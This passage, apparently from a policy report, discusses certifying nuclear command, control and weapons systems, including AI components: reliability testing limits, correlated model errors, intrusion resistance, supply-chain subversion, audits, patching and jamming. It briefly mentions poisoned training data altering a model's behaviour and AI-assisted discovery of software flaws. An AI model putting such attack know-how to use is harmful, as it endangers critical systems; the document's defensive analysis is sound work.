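A common cause of this kind produced a false alarm in the United States in November 1979, when somebody mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational warning computer. Lin points out that a realistic tape would supply all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so requiring infrared and radar to agree would not expose the error. He thinks an AI program asked to combine the sensor data would almost certainly have reported an attack. A person or system could recognise the error only by using information other than the sensor data.

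The leaders' figure of 0.01 is open to the same doubt. If the leaders see only what the program and the officers send them, they have little reason to disbelieve a report that has convinced everyone else. The figure could then be close to 1, which would put the starting case at about one in 100,000 a year.

Even with rough figures, engineers can use a tree like this to decide what to improve first. In the common-cause case, separating the sensor channels would improve reliability far more than making each sensor more accurate.

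### How many tests the figures would need

Finding the weak point in a design is easier than certifying that the design meets the limit, because a certifier needs evidence that the figures are right. Testing is the obvious source. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, it will get through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p must run enough trials to bring that probability down to 0.05:

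(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Testing the sensors' figure of 0.001 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and testing the officers' 0.01 would take about 300. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7/p. Testing the proposed limit of one in ten million a year would take 3/p, or 30 million years of operating one system without an accidental launch.

If the sensors, officers and leaders fail independently, testers can try each one separately, in about 3,600 trials altogether, and multiply the results. Without that assumption, testers have to try the officers on 300 false reports that fooled the sensors, and finding that many would take about 300,000 false reports. The leaders would have to be tested on 300 reports that fooled both the sensors and the officers. Collecting those would take about 30 million false reports, or 30 million years at one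 a year.

Software engineers reached much the same conclusion decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems that must work almost perfectly, and named the arming of nuclear warheads among the uses that worried them. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester running one copy would expect to wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

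Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used failure data from six programs in an earlier experiment to project how reliability would grow as programmers removed bugs. They estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed for each program to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why software reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In their data from a command and control system, nearly twelve times as much running time made the average gap between failures less than four times as long.

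If an assessor knows only that a program has run for some period without failing, the chance that it will run for the same period again without failing is about even. An assessor who has seen 1,000 hours of failure-free operation and expects a million more is therefore basing nearly all of that confidence on something other than that record.

Software that rarely receives an input is an exception, because testers can run years of inputs quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected time to test it to their reliability target is only 16 days. At the same speed, testers could run 30 million simulated threat reports in about five weeks through a program that evaluated one report a year. Most warning software processes a continuous stream of sensor data, so it doesn't qualify, but a program that evaluated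 only finished reports might.

The simulation then becomes the weak point. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject eighteen years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They remained unsure whether testers could trust the simulator and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each answer is correct. Nobody has sensor recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to build the simulator partly from theory. Tests of the officers and leaders would still have to run at human speed.

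### How consistently AI models answer

Conventional software normally gives the same answer to the same input. Many AI models include some randomness, so their answers to the same input may vary, and a small change in a question's wording or layout can also change the answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in 18 recent models. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

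The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all sixteen attempts right when given four attempts at every question in a family. Those five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models reached 18.6%.

These rates are unsuitable for an event tree for a warning system. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the rates overstate how often models fail on easy tasks in general. They also tested general-purpose models, and a program that sorts missile tracks would probably be much narrower. The pattern of errors is more informative because it affects whether one check can catch another's mistakes.

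Asking the same model again would catch few of its errors. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts, and at least one of four attempts was right on 97.9% of questions. When it was wrong, it was usually wrong on all four attempts, so taking a vote among them would add hardly any protection.

Using a different company's model may not help much either. In one family of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts at that variant, and 11 in total on the other three. This is another example of the common-cause problem, here in models from three competing companies. A tester who used only the other three variants would have seen little sign of trouble, and if a system had combined several of the models, all of them would often have been wrong.

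People did best on questions about images and worst on logic and arithmetic, while the models did the reverse, so an officer who looks at the original image might catch what the model missed. But Kelly and colleagues had their volunteers work alone, without seeing any model's answer. An officer who sees the program's answer first may lose some of that independence through automation bias. The volunteers were also not especially reliable. Even with no deadline, a single person answered the selected questions incorrectly about 9% of the time.

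Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra computing time did little to prevent them. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its sixteen-in-a-row score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and procedural questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual questions. If the same is true of models that read satellite images, more reasoning time would not make them much more reliable.

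### Proof, diverse designs and operating history

Formal proof avoids the need to sample inputs by showing mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input, including those no tester would think to try. But Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that the proof might contain a mistake, and that it applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

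Mistakes in proofs are now a smaller worry, because computers can check every step and AI is making such proofs easier to produce. Kelly and colleagues mention a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. But what is proved may still not match reality. Engineers could prove that a program raises the alarm only when infrared and radar data agree, and it would still raise the alarm for a training tape that imitated both. For a learned model, even writing the specification is hard, since nobody can define mathematically everything that looks like a missile. Proof is better suited to narrow properties, such as never sending a launch signal without two separate human actions.

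Another kind of protection is design diversity, in which separate teams write versions of a program to the same specification and the system compares their outputs. If each of three versions failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion.

Separately written programs do not fail independently. Butler and Finelli recount an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so if one team's program fails on an input, another team's is more likely to fail on it too. They find that using separately written versions improves reliability, but by much less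 than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would suggest.

Testing may not reveal shared failures. Butler and Finelli imagine software versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, with joint failures once in ten million hours. Testers could run the system for a century and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would rate the system as more than 300 times safer than it was.

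Pairing a complex program with a very simple checker can make a system much more reliable. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that if the checker is small enough, an assessor can estimate the probability that it contains no faults at all. Suppose an AI program fails on one input in 1,000, and the assessor estimates a one-in-1,000 chance that its checker has any fault. The chance that both fail on a given input is then no more than about one in a million. Multiplying the two probabilities is reasonable because whether the checker has a fault does not depend on the input. However, a simple checker can confirm that two people turned their keys but cannot judge whether an attack is real.

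Operating history is the evidence officials can most easily point to. The United States has kept large nuclear forces on alert since the late 1950s without a known accidental launch. By the 3/p rule, nearly seventy years without one support 95% confidence only that the risk is below about one in 23 a year. Even this figure assumes an unchanged system, but the computers, sensors and procedures have changed many times. A contractor's good record also adds little. Under the simple model that Littlewood and Strigini use, a contractor that has succeeded on all ten of its past projects still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short on the next.

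Combining all this evidence raises confidence somewhat, but in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini did not think it could raise confidence close to what the most extreme targets require. In 2011 they still held that view for some systems, but said that no single numerical limit applied to all software. They recommend designing the wider system so that it does not need near-perfect software. British nuclear regulators took this approach in draft guidance from 1991, telling assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

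*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that military AI should meet established safety thresholds instead of relying on general tests of ability. One example it gives is the safety integrity levels that engineers use for critical systems. The strictest level allows between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. With one false report a year, the proposed limit on accidental launch is a hundred times stricter than one failure in 100,000 demands. If assessors credited an AI program with no better than one failure in 10,000, other safeguards would have to be independent of the program and reduce the risk by a further factor of 1,000.

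### Objections to a numerical limit

An event tree treats failures as random, but an attacker would look for conditions in which several safeguards fail together. Multiplying the safeguards' ordinary failure rates would therefore be of very little use in estimating the risk of a successful attack. Past incidents are also a poor guide to how often someone will attempt one.

Analysts can partly avoid this by assuming that an intrusion has succeeded and calculating what protection is left. If an intruder controlled the sensor data in the invented tree, the sensors' figure would become 1, and the officers and leaders would let through one false report in 10,000. This calculation doesn't require predicting the attacker's behaviour, but it is valid only if the attacker can't reach the remaining checks. States would still need separate security requirements. As Khlaaf and Myers West note, safety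 and security affect each other, so the same engineers would have to examine both.

Human error rates in a nuclear crisis are also hard to estimate. Hardly any national leaders have had to judge a live warning of nuclear attack, and people in exercises usually know the attack isn't real. Saltini and Pan concede that risk assessment is poor at accounting for human, organisational and cultural factors.

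A yearly average can also conceal a short period of great danger. Suppose that one week in the year is a crisis in which everyone half expects an attack, and that the officers and leaders each accept half of the false reports that reach them. If false reports are equally likely in any week, that week contributes

1/52 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.000005

which is nearly fifty times as much as the rest of the year put together.

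Littlewood and Strigini recommend testing how much the result changes under the worst plausible assumptions. An assessor could do that here by using the crisis figures for the whole year. The officers and leaders together would then stop only three in four false reports. To stay within the limit, the equipment would have to miss no more than four false reports in ten million, and confirming that would take about 7.5 million independent trials. The cautious assumption is sensible, but it requires the equipment to be more reliable, and testing can't practically confirm that either.

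Like the Pentagon's surety standards, a limit on accidental launches leaves out the "always" half of the always/never rule, which requires that weapons work whenever a genuine order is given. Requiring one more person to confirm every order, for example, would make a mistaken launch less likely, but if that person were unreachable one time in 100, it would also add about a 1% chance that a genuine order would fail.

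The remedy is to set one limit for accidental launches and another for failed launch orders, and to judge every design against both. Littlewood and Strigini similarly point out that an alarm's effect on safety depends on missed warnings as well as false ones. States would be reluctant to share the figure for failed orders, because an adversary could read it as the chance of escaping retaliation. They could still use it privately, which would stop designers from making a weapon look safer by making it less likely to work when ordered.

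Perhaps the most serious worry is that officials would believe a calculated risk such as one in ten million. Saltini and Pan argue that pledges of human control create a false sense of security, and a number could do the same with more apparent authority. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect oppose using probabilities for design faults at all, partly because they think it invites self-delusion. Lin lists conditions that make a use of AI less risky, including low stakes, time for people to review the output and a clear way to tell whether it is right. He argues that these conditions have no common scale, so policymakers should consider how many of them an application meets rather than rely on a single figure.

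Lin's list is easier to apply, and its users would rightly favour predictive maintenance over advice on whether to launch. But it could not show them that a shared data channel had made a system fifty times more dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini defend using probabilities because an honest calculation may show how little evidence there is. They would attach a level of confidence to every claim because assessors can rarely collect enough evidence to remove all doubt, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) explain. An official told that a system met the limit with 60% confidence would have less excuse for complacency than one who saw only the limit.

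Saltini and Pan acknowledge that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little the existing pledges guarantee. The stronger reason to try is that this kind of assessment can show more clearly that a system fails than that it passes. If one credible sequence of events has a probability above one in ten million a year, the design breaches the limit and can be rejected without further testing. A total below the limit is less conclusive, because the analysts may have missed a sequence or counted two linked safeguards as independent. A certifier could therefore reasonably use the limit to reject systems, but would need structural rules and other evidence before approving one.

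## Resistance to intrusion

Resistance to intrusion is a system's ability to prevent unauthorised access to its software, hardware and data, and to limit the harm an intruder can do after gaining access. Security engineers try to protect a system's confidentiality, its integrity (data and commands are genuine and unaltered) and its availability (it works when people need it). In a nuclear weapons system, a loss of integrity could lead to an unauthorised launch, and a loss of availability could prevent the president from launching.

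A failure rate cannot measure resistance to intrusion. Suppose exactly one of the 2⁶⁴ possible 64-bit messages to a program gives the sender control of it. A reliability test that sent random messages would hit that one about once in 18 billion billion attempts, so the program would look almost perfect, but an intruder who knew the message would succeed on the first attempt.

An intruder who gains access in peacetime might do nothing until a crisis, so years of normal operation are weak evidence that nobody has access. Unlike random faults, which do not adapt to repairs, an intruder can learn from a failed attempt and try something else.

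An intruder can also exploit a shared flaw to trigger a common-cause failure. If 400 missiles ran the same software, someone who found one flaw in it might be able to disable them all.

### Three ways to state a threshold

A certifier can require particular protections, specify the kind of adversary the system must withstand, or have independent testers try to break in, instead of setting a maximum failure rate.

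A list of required protections, or controls, is the easiest kind of standard to check. It might require the developer to limit who can log in, encrypt stored data and record every change. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a study by a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, proposed something similar for the Pentagon's networks and compared it to a building code. Networks could differ, but all would have to meet the same minimum standards, and auditors would check compliance.

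A list of required controls can serve as a threshold, because a system that lacks any of them fails. But an auditor who confirms that a control exists may not learn whether it works, or whether two controls interfere with each other. A list also tends to cover mainly known weaknesses.

Naming an adversary deals with the severity of the threat, which a list leaves out. The Defense Science Board sorted attackers into six tiers by skill and resources:

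| Tiers | What the attackers can do | What the board expected of defenders |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Exploit flaws that are already publicly known | Good defences can stop them |
| III and IV | Discover unknown flaws and exploit them | Fixing known flaws is not enough, so defenders must also plan to limit the damage |
| V and VI | Create flaws in well-protected systems, for example by altering parts before delivery | Full defence is impossible, so the country must also deter attacks |

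Tier V and VI attackers can spend billions of dollars and several years on an operation. Only a few states could do this in 2013, and the board gave the United States, China and Russia as examples. Only Tier VI attackers can combine hacking with spies and military force, and run many such operations at once.

A certifier could require a system to survive a Tier VI attack, but nobody could test this directly, because no test team has a foreign state's budget. The certifier would have to rely on intelligence about what adversaries can do, and that intelligence may be wrong or out of date. The tiers rank attackers by capability, but as the Defense Science Board noted, even the most capable states use the simplest method that will work. A system built to resist Tier VI attackers therefore also needs basic protections such as secure passwords and current software updates.

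The Defense Science Board concluded that nobody could fully defend against Tier V and VI attacks, but it wanted STRATCOM to ensure that NC3 and the nuclear delivery systems would remain available during one. These positions are consistent if the aim is to keep the systems working after an intruder has got in. The board defined resilience as "the ability to provide acceptable operations despite disruption".

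A minimum standard for nuclear weapons systems could use the same idea. A certifier would assume that an intruder controls any one computer, then require that the system can still carry a genuine order and cannot produce a false one. This requirement is demanding, and engineers would also have to apply it to software that several computers share.

The Defense Science Board found in 2013 that most American nuclear systems had not been assessed end to end against a Tier V or VI attack, although officials regularly evaluated their reliability and readiness. A 2007 Air Force study had examined part of this question for land-based missiles. Any later assessments are probably classified.

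Adversarial testing, in which a "red team" tries to defeat the system as an attacker would, produces the most direct evidence. In exercises that the Defense Science Board reviewed, small red teams using tools from the internet quickly did so much damage that the organisers typically had to restart the exercise without the intrusion. These exercises covered military systems in general, and the board did not report separate results for nuclear ones. They still show that a force can have many security rules and remain easy to disrupt.

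A clean test result shows only that one team found no way in with the time and tools it had. Testers also cannot attack a live launch system freely, since they might disable it by accident. The result becomes less reliable whenever the software changes or attackers get better tools.

These approaches work better together. Evaluators can use a list of controls to decide whether a system is ready for testing, and the adversary tier to decide how much time and access the testers get. For a Tier IV standard, the testers might have six months, the source code and an ordinary employee's login. The system would fail if they could alter a command or block a genuine one. The Air Force's cross-check analysis already follows part of this approach, because its independent examiners read the code and consider whether a developer planted a fault.

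Testing of this kind would also produce useful measurements. The Defense Science Board found no metric that directly determined or predicted how secure a system was. It suggested that the Pentagon measure the average time to detect a successful attack and the time to recover from one. Red-team tests help with measuring detection time because the team knows exactly when it got in, whereas defenders cannot measure it for intrusions they never notice.

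### Subversion before delivery

Even a very good red team may miss a fault that an adversary built into the equipment. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen typewriters altered by Soviet intelligence reached the American embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad, where they transmitted nearly everything typed on them. According to the Defense Science Board, the United States learned of the operation only because another country's intelligence service told it. The board also reported that counterfeit parts from commercial suppliers were widespread in Pentagon systems. Most counterfeiters presumably want money, but the presence of their parts shows that a buyer can install a part without knowing where it came from.

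NNSA's Nuclear Enterprise Assurance programme is meant to prevent and detect subversion and to limit its effects. Subversion here means deliberate tampering with a weapon or with the tools and processes used to make it. The current rules are in Department of Energy Order 452.4E, *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), which took effect in August 2026 and replaced a 2024 version.

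The order covers both halves of the always/never rule. "Deliberate unauthorized use" means a nuclear detonation that the national command authorities did not authorise, or the theft of a nuclear explosive. "Denial of authorized use" means any unauthorised act that would stop a weapon from working as intended. An adversary might find denial more attractive, because a hidden fault that made many warheads fail would weaken American retaliation without causing an explosion.

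The Department of Energy requires protection at each stage of a weapon's life:

- During design and purchasing, NNSA and its contractors must secure the supply chain, apply cybersecurity to sourcing and coding, and share information with other agencies about threats and suppliers.
- During production, they must evaluate component designs, manufacturing and test equipment. Test equipment matters because a subverted tester could approve a bad part.
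- During assembly, the features that prevent unauthorised use must be present and working as early as practicable. They must stay in place for as long as practicable when workers take a weapon apart.
- Once a weapon is in the stockpile, inspectors must verify that its use-control devices still meet their requirements and that nobody has altered them.

NNSA and its contractors must also assess whether weapons, components or code have already been subverted, and must evaluate documented evidence that they have not been. This is a stronger requirement than asking suppliers to promise good security. But the order does not specify how much evidence is enough or which tier of adversary the weapons must withstand. It refers only to "credible existing and emerging threats" and leaves the detailed requirements to a separate NNSA directive. An outsider could tell from the order whether an assessment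 had taken place, but not what result would keep a component out of a weapon.

The Department of Energy makes one official, the assistant deputy administrator for stockpile management, responsible for overseeing Nuclear Enterprise Assurance and leading its steering group. The same official accepts, on behalf of NNSA's weapons office, the risks that the programme identifies. An official who must also keep the stockpile on schedule may find it hard to reject a suspect part. NNSA's field offices provide a partial check, because the order requires them to conduct audits based on independent reviews.

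The order also requires officials to consider whether protecting one aspect of surety would harm another, and to document any trade-off. The record would let a later reviewer see who accepted the trade-off and why.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has published two audits of how NNSA manages such risks. For GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), auditors worked from March 2020 to September 2022. They compared NNSA and the seven contractors that run its sites against six basic practices drawn from federal guidance:

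1. Assign people to specific cybersecurity roles.
2. Maintain a strategy for managing cybersecurity risk.
3. Keep policies and plans up to date.
4. Assess risks across the whole organisation.
5. Identify shared protections that individual systems can rely on.
6. Maintain a strategy for monitoring risks continuously.

NNSA did much better with ordinary computers than with factories or weapons:

| Environment | What it includes | NNSA's progress by spring 2022 |
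|---|---|---|
| Traditional information technology | Computers for designing weapons and modelling their performance | Four practices complete, two partly complete |
| Operational technology | Manufacturing equipment, testers and building controls | No practices complete |
| Nuclear weapons information technology | Digital systems inside warheads and bombs or in contact with them | One practice complete, work under way on four, no separate risk strategy |

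The audit did not cover missiles, bombers or NC3, which belong to the Pentagon. GAO assessed the contractors only on traditional computers because NNSA had not yet written guidance for contractors in the other two environments. All seven contractors had completed three of the six practices, but none had a complete strategy for continuous monitoring.

The gap in the factories was probably the most serious. NNSA officials estimated that the sites had more than 200,000 pieces of operational technology, including about 46,000 at Kansas City. They managed its security under a programme for ordinary computers, even though factory equipment may lack passwords, encryption and error logs. An effort to write suitable rules began in 2018, and three years later officials still described it as in its "inception" phase.

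Oversight of subcontractors was also inconsistent. NNSA's contracts required the seven site contractors to make sure that their subcontractors followed its cybersecurity rules, but representatives of three told GAO that they had no obligation to monitor this. In May 2021, a ransomware attack hit Sol Oriens, a subcontractor to an NNSA contractor. According to media reports that GAO cites, the attackers posted invoices for NNSA contracts and descriptions of research projects. The company said it had no indication that the attack had involved classified or critical security information.

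The second audit, GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023), examined whether NNSA knew which systems it had to protect. By May 2023 most sites had chosen one factory system or component to assess as a learning exercise. Only the Nevada site had broken down its most critical capability into separate systems, assessed the risks to each and identified remedies.

NNSA had no official definition of nuclear weapons information technology, so it had no inventory of it. This is less serious because NNSA did have detailed information about every component in each weapon. A more important gap was the lack of realistic models of the cyber threats to its weapons, which experts identified in a series of exercises that took a fictional weapon through its life cycle. Without such a model, a certifier could not say which adversary a weapon had to survive. Officials told GAO that they were developing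 such a model and expected it to be ready for independent assessment in June 2023.

Older warheads have some protection because they contain little digital equipment. NNSA officials thought designs such as the W78 had few systems at risk. Designs due to enter the stockpile after 2030 may have more of them. In 2023 the W80-4 programme had approval to use a tailored version of NNSA's planned risk framework, while managers of the W87-1 were still evaluating its requirements.

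By July 2026, GAO had listed all nine recommendations from its 2022 audit as implemented. NNSA had adopted a risk strategy for weapons technology in September 2023. A year later it issued a new cybersecurity directive, which covers weapons and factory equipment and requires contractors to monitor their subcontractors. GAO made no recommendations in its 2023 audit and does not appear to have published a later audit on the subject.

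GAO can count a recommendation as implemented even if NNSA has not fixed the underlying problem. For factory equipment, GAO had asked NNSA only to identify the resources it needed, and closed the recommendation after NNSA produced a business case in February 2024. GAO also recommended that NNSA require third-party validation of contractors' and subcontractors' security. It closed that recommendation after the new directive required a monitoring programme that NNSA officials would approve, but did not mention a third party in its explanation.

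Both audits relied on documents, interviews and written answers. They are good evidence of how well NNSA was managing its security, but the auditors did not try to break into any systems.

### Additional requirements for AI systems

An AI model needs protection at points that ordinary software does not have. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) applies to every AI system the department operates, including AI in weapons, but has no special provisions for nuclear systems.

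The guide extends the Pentagon's usual catalogue of controls to cover the model and its training data. Teams should document where the data came from and protect it from tampering, since poisoned data can change what a model learns. Before putting a model into service, they should decide under what conditions they will retrain it. They also need to decide when it will stop learning, because a model that keeps learning gives an adversary more opportunities to influence it. Once in service, the model should be monitored for departures from its trained behaviour.

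The Department of Defense also tells teams to retest a model after they repair the computer system that hosts it, in case the repair has affected the model. A security update could therefore create more work for testers even if it didn't change the model.

The host system needs an authorisation to operate, and the model goes through a separate security assessment that becomes part of the host's file. Adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorisation, although the responsible official can demand one. This may be reasonable for a program that sorts maintenance records. In a warning system, however, a new model could change which objects the system reports as missiles, so a nuclear certifier should treat the model as a new system.

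The guide describes itself as guidance and best practice, and it sets no threshold. It says there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" about which security criteria are sufficient. Each part of the Department of Defense sets its own risk tolerance. If a scan finds a serious flaw that the team cannot fix before deployment, the department lets the responsible official approve the system anyway and record the reasons. In some cases officials may also accept the risk of not monitoring the system.

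This flexibility makes sense for guidance that covers everything from office software to weapons, but someone would have to turn parts of it into fixed rules before a nuclear certifier could use it. For example, a rule could bar any model from service while its host system has a serious unrepaired flaw.

### A more capable adversary

The 2013 tiers reflected how much skill and money each kind of attack took at the time. Finding an unknown flaw required expertise that the much larger number of attackers below Tier III lacked. AI models can now find serious unknown flaws in widely used software, so an attacker who could once use only published techniques may be able to have a model do that work. A system designed to resist Tier II attackers may now face Tier III attacks from the same people.

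AI probably makes less difference to the most sophisticated attacks, because altering parts in a factory or recruiting an insider still takes people, access and time. The Defense Science Board expected American deterrence to remain viable only because the few states capable of such attacks had much to lose and the United States could probably identify the attacker. Both assumptions would become less secure if AI let more groups cause comparable damage through software alone.

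Nuclear systems have some advantages in resisting intrusion because outsiders cannot easily obtain classified code to examine, and older weapons contain little software. These advantages are smaller where a factory or communications link uses commercial products that anyone can buy and study. NNSA's hundreds of thousands of factory systems are therefore a greater concern than they were when officials first estimated their number.

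Defenders can use the same AI models, and they have the source code. Examiners could search a program for flaws before it enters service, although they would have to run the models on classified computers to avoid disclosing weapon code. A search that found no flaws would be useful evidence only until better tools appeared, so certifiers should have the code searched again whenever the tools improve substantially.

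Cryptography can fail even when programmers have made no mistakes. Many encryption methods depend on mathematical problems with no publicly known fast solution. A mathematical discovery could weaken one of these methods in every system that uses it, and AI models that can do original mathematics make such discoveries more likely. Quantum computers are a separate threat, and in 2024 the United States published its first encryption standards designed to withstand them.

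How urgently an algorithm needs replacing depends partly on what it protects. An adversary can copy encrypted weapon designs today and read them after a breakthrough twenty years from now, so replacing the algorithm later will not protect the copies. For launch orders, the greater danger is forgery. Replacing the algorithm before it is broken removes that danger, because the system will no longer accept messages authenticated with the old one.

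A weakened algorithm could also undermine certification decisions that were sound when made. Under the Air Force's software manual, a component that only passes on an encrypted critical signal, and cannot interpret it, does not count as nuclear critical. If the encryption failed, that component might be able to alter the signal, even if its code had not changed. Certifiers should therefore record which exemptions depend on which algorithms. The United States does not publish which algorithms protect its nuclear orders, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a new discovery affects them.

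Replacing a cryptographic algorithm throughout NC3 would be slow. Both ends of every link have to change, and some of the equipment is in missile silos, in aircraft or on submarines that may be at sea for months. If a command post switched first, a submarine's receiver might reject a genuine order. Accepting both algorithms during the changeover would avoid this, but the submarine would remain exposed to the weaker one. Designers can make replacement easier by keeping the cryptography in a separate module, but this adds code to review and settings that somebody could get wrong.

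### Patching certified software

Certification conflicts with prompt security updates. Under the Air Force's manual, independent examiners study one version of a nuclear critical program, and the Air Force installs only that version. Ordinary security practice, however, is to patch known flaws quickly. For example, the Department of Defense tells owners of AI systems to install patches for the commercial software flaws that US Cyber Command announces.

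An unreviewed patch might introduce a fault or malicious code. Even a trusted supplier's software is not necessarily safe. GAO recounts that Russia's foreign intelligence service compromised several federal agencies through widely used SolarWinds software. But delaying a patch until it has been fully reviewed leaves the system vulnerable to anyone who knows about the flaw it fixes.

The size of the backlog depends on how fast people find flaws and how long each repair takes:

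average number of open flaws = flaws found per year × years to repair and certify each one

Suppose people find 12 flaws a year in a certified system and each repair takes six months. The system will have an average of 12 × 0.5 = 6 known flaws awaiting repair. If AI tools raised the number found to 120 a year, the average would rise to 60. Each repair would have to take about 18 days to bring the average back to 6.

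These figures are invented, but the relationship does not depend on how often intruders attack, which nobody can predict. A higher count means that an adversary with similar tools could probably find many of the same flaws, although the program is no worse than before, since the flaws existed before anyone found them. The surge might pass once the tools have found most of what they can.

The most dependable way to reduce the backlog is to cut the amount of critical software. The Air Force's bans on unused code and general-purpose computers help because they leave less code to patch. Modern equipment that relies on a large commercial operating system loses much of this benefit.

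Isolation can give engineers more time to patch the software that remains. The Defense Science Board recommended separating older systems from the Pentagon's main network if their owners could not maintain them promptly. In 2017, according to Federal News Network, another of the board's task forces advised that new nuclear weapons systems should not be "networked by default". If data can flow out of a critical system but not into it, engineers can patch the software outside it more freely. But the barrier then becomes critical too, and somebody will eventually find a flaw in it. Isolation also does not protect against a fault that was in the equipment when it arrived.

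The Pentagon is also developing continuous authorisation, in which active defence and constant monitoring help a system keep its approval. This suits software that changes every week, but not nuclear critical software, which the Air Force bars from continuous release.

A faster review of small changes is a better compromise. Examiners could concentrate on the altered code and confirm that the rest of the program was identical to the certified version. They would then have to repeat the tests of the whole system, because the Air Force refuses to certify such software piece by piece. AI could speed up the reading, but a model that reviewed its own patch might repeat its mistakes.

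A certifier could make repair time part of the threshold. Before a system entered service, its developer would have to show that it could repair a serious flaw and recertify the system within, say, 30 days. The certifier could test this by planting a harmless flaw in a copy of the program and timing the repair and recertification.

The developer and the military operator would also have to agree in advance on what to do during those 30 days. If the flaw could let an intruder send a command, it would usually be right to disconnect the affected part, as long as another route could still carry a genuine order. If the flaw could only delay one of several redundant links, leaving the certified version in place might be safer than rushing to install an unexamined patch.

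## Working through jamming and denial of service

Availability is the share of the time that a system works when people need it. If a radio link runs for an average of 99 hours before it fails and then takes an hour to repair, its availability is 99 ÷ (99 + 1), or 99%. That figure doesn't show how long each outage lasts. A link with 99% availability might drop out for a little over half a second every minute, which would hardly delay a launch order, or it might fail once a year for more than three and a half days, and an order sent during that time would not arrive. A useful standard therefore has to limit the longest outage as well as set a minimum availability.

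Jamming blocks a radio signal with a stronger one, and the link usually recovers when the jammer stops. A denial-of-service attack overloads or disables a computer or network so that genuine messages can't get through. The hardware may be undamaged, but somebody has to clear the fault. If a satellite, antenna or command post is physically destroyed, the loss could last for the rest of a war. To people inside a command post, any of these may look like an ordinary breakdown. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, recommends planning on the assumption that nobody can immediately tell who is behind a non-physical attack.

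### Why losing contact is dangerous

Deterrence depends on an adversary believing that a state could still strike back after a nuclear attack. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, points out that weaknesses in command and control make this ability harder to obtain than much of the writing on nuclear strategy assumes. A missile that survives an attack is no use if the order to launch it cannot get through. According to Bracken (2020), in *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, it was clear by the 1980s that communications were the weakest part of the American nuclear forces, so buying more weapons would have done little to help.

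Leaders who expect to be cut off from their forces have a reason to order a launch while the order can still get through, or to authorise officers in advance to launch without them. Either choice makes a mistaken war more likely. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* finds that highly centralised command nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States threatened to consider using nuclear weapons if an adversary attacked its command and control. Acton (2018), in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, called this the wrong solution to a real problem. The threat may discourage an attack, but it also makes it more dangerous to mistake a computer failure for an attack.

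Leaders also need communications to show restraint or to end a war. Bracken gives the example of 11 September 2001, when the United States raised its military alert level. Vladimir Putin asked for reassurance about the alert, but the White House could not reach the US president for a response, although the hijackers had not been trying to disrupt communications.

### Several unlike paths

The United States sends nuclear orders over several paths that use different equipment, so that one kind of attack is unlikely to block them all. Most of the strengths and weaknesses below come from Hays.

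| Path | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protected satellites | Resist jamming and reach forces over great distances | Adversaries are developing weapons that can disrupt or destroy them |
| Command aircraft | Can work after the loss of command posts on the ground | Need airbases, refuelling and safe airspace |
| Very low frequency radio | Reaches submerged submarines | Carries little data and needs very long antennas |
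| Cables and telephone lines | Radio jamming does not affect the cable itself | Routes and end points are fixed |

These paths partly overlap. The E-6B aircraft, for instance, can receive an order by satellite and pass it to submarines by very low frequency radio through a long trailing wire. Losing the aircraft would therefore weaken two of the paths.

An invented example shows how much the separation matters. Suppose that an order can travel over three paths and that each is unavailable 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the probability that all three are down is

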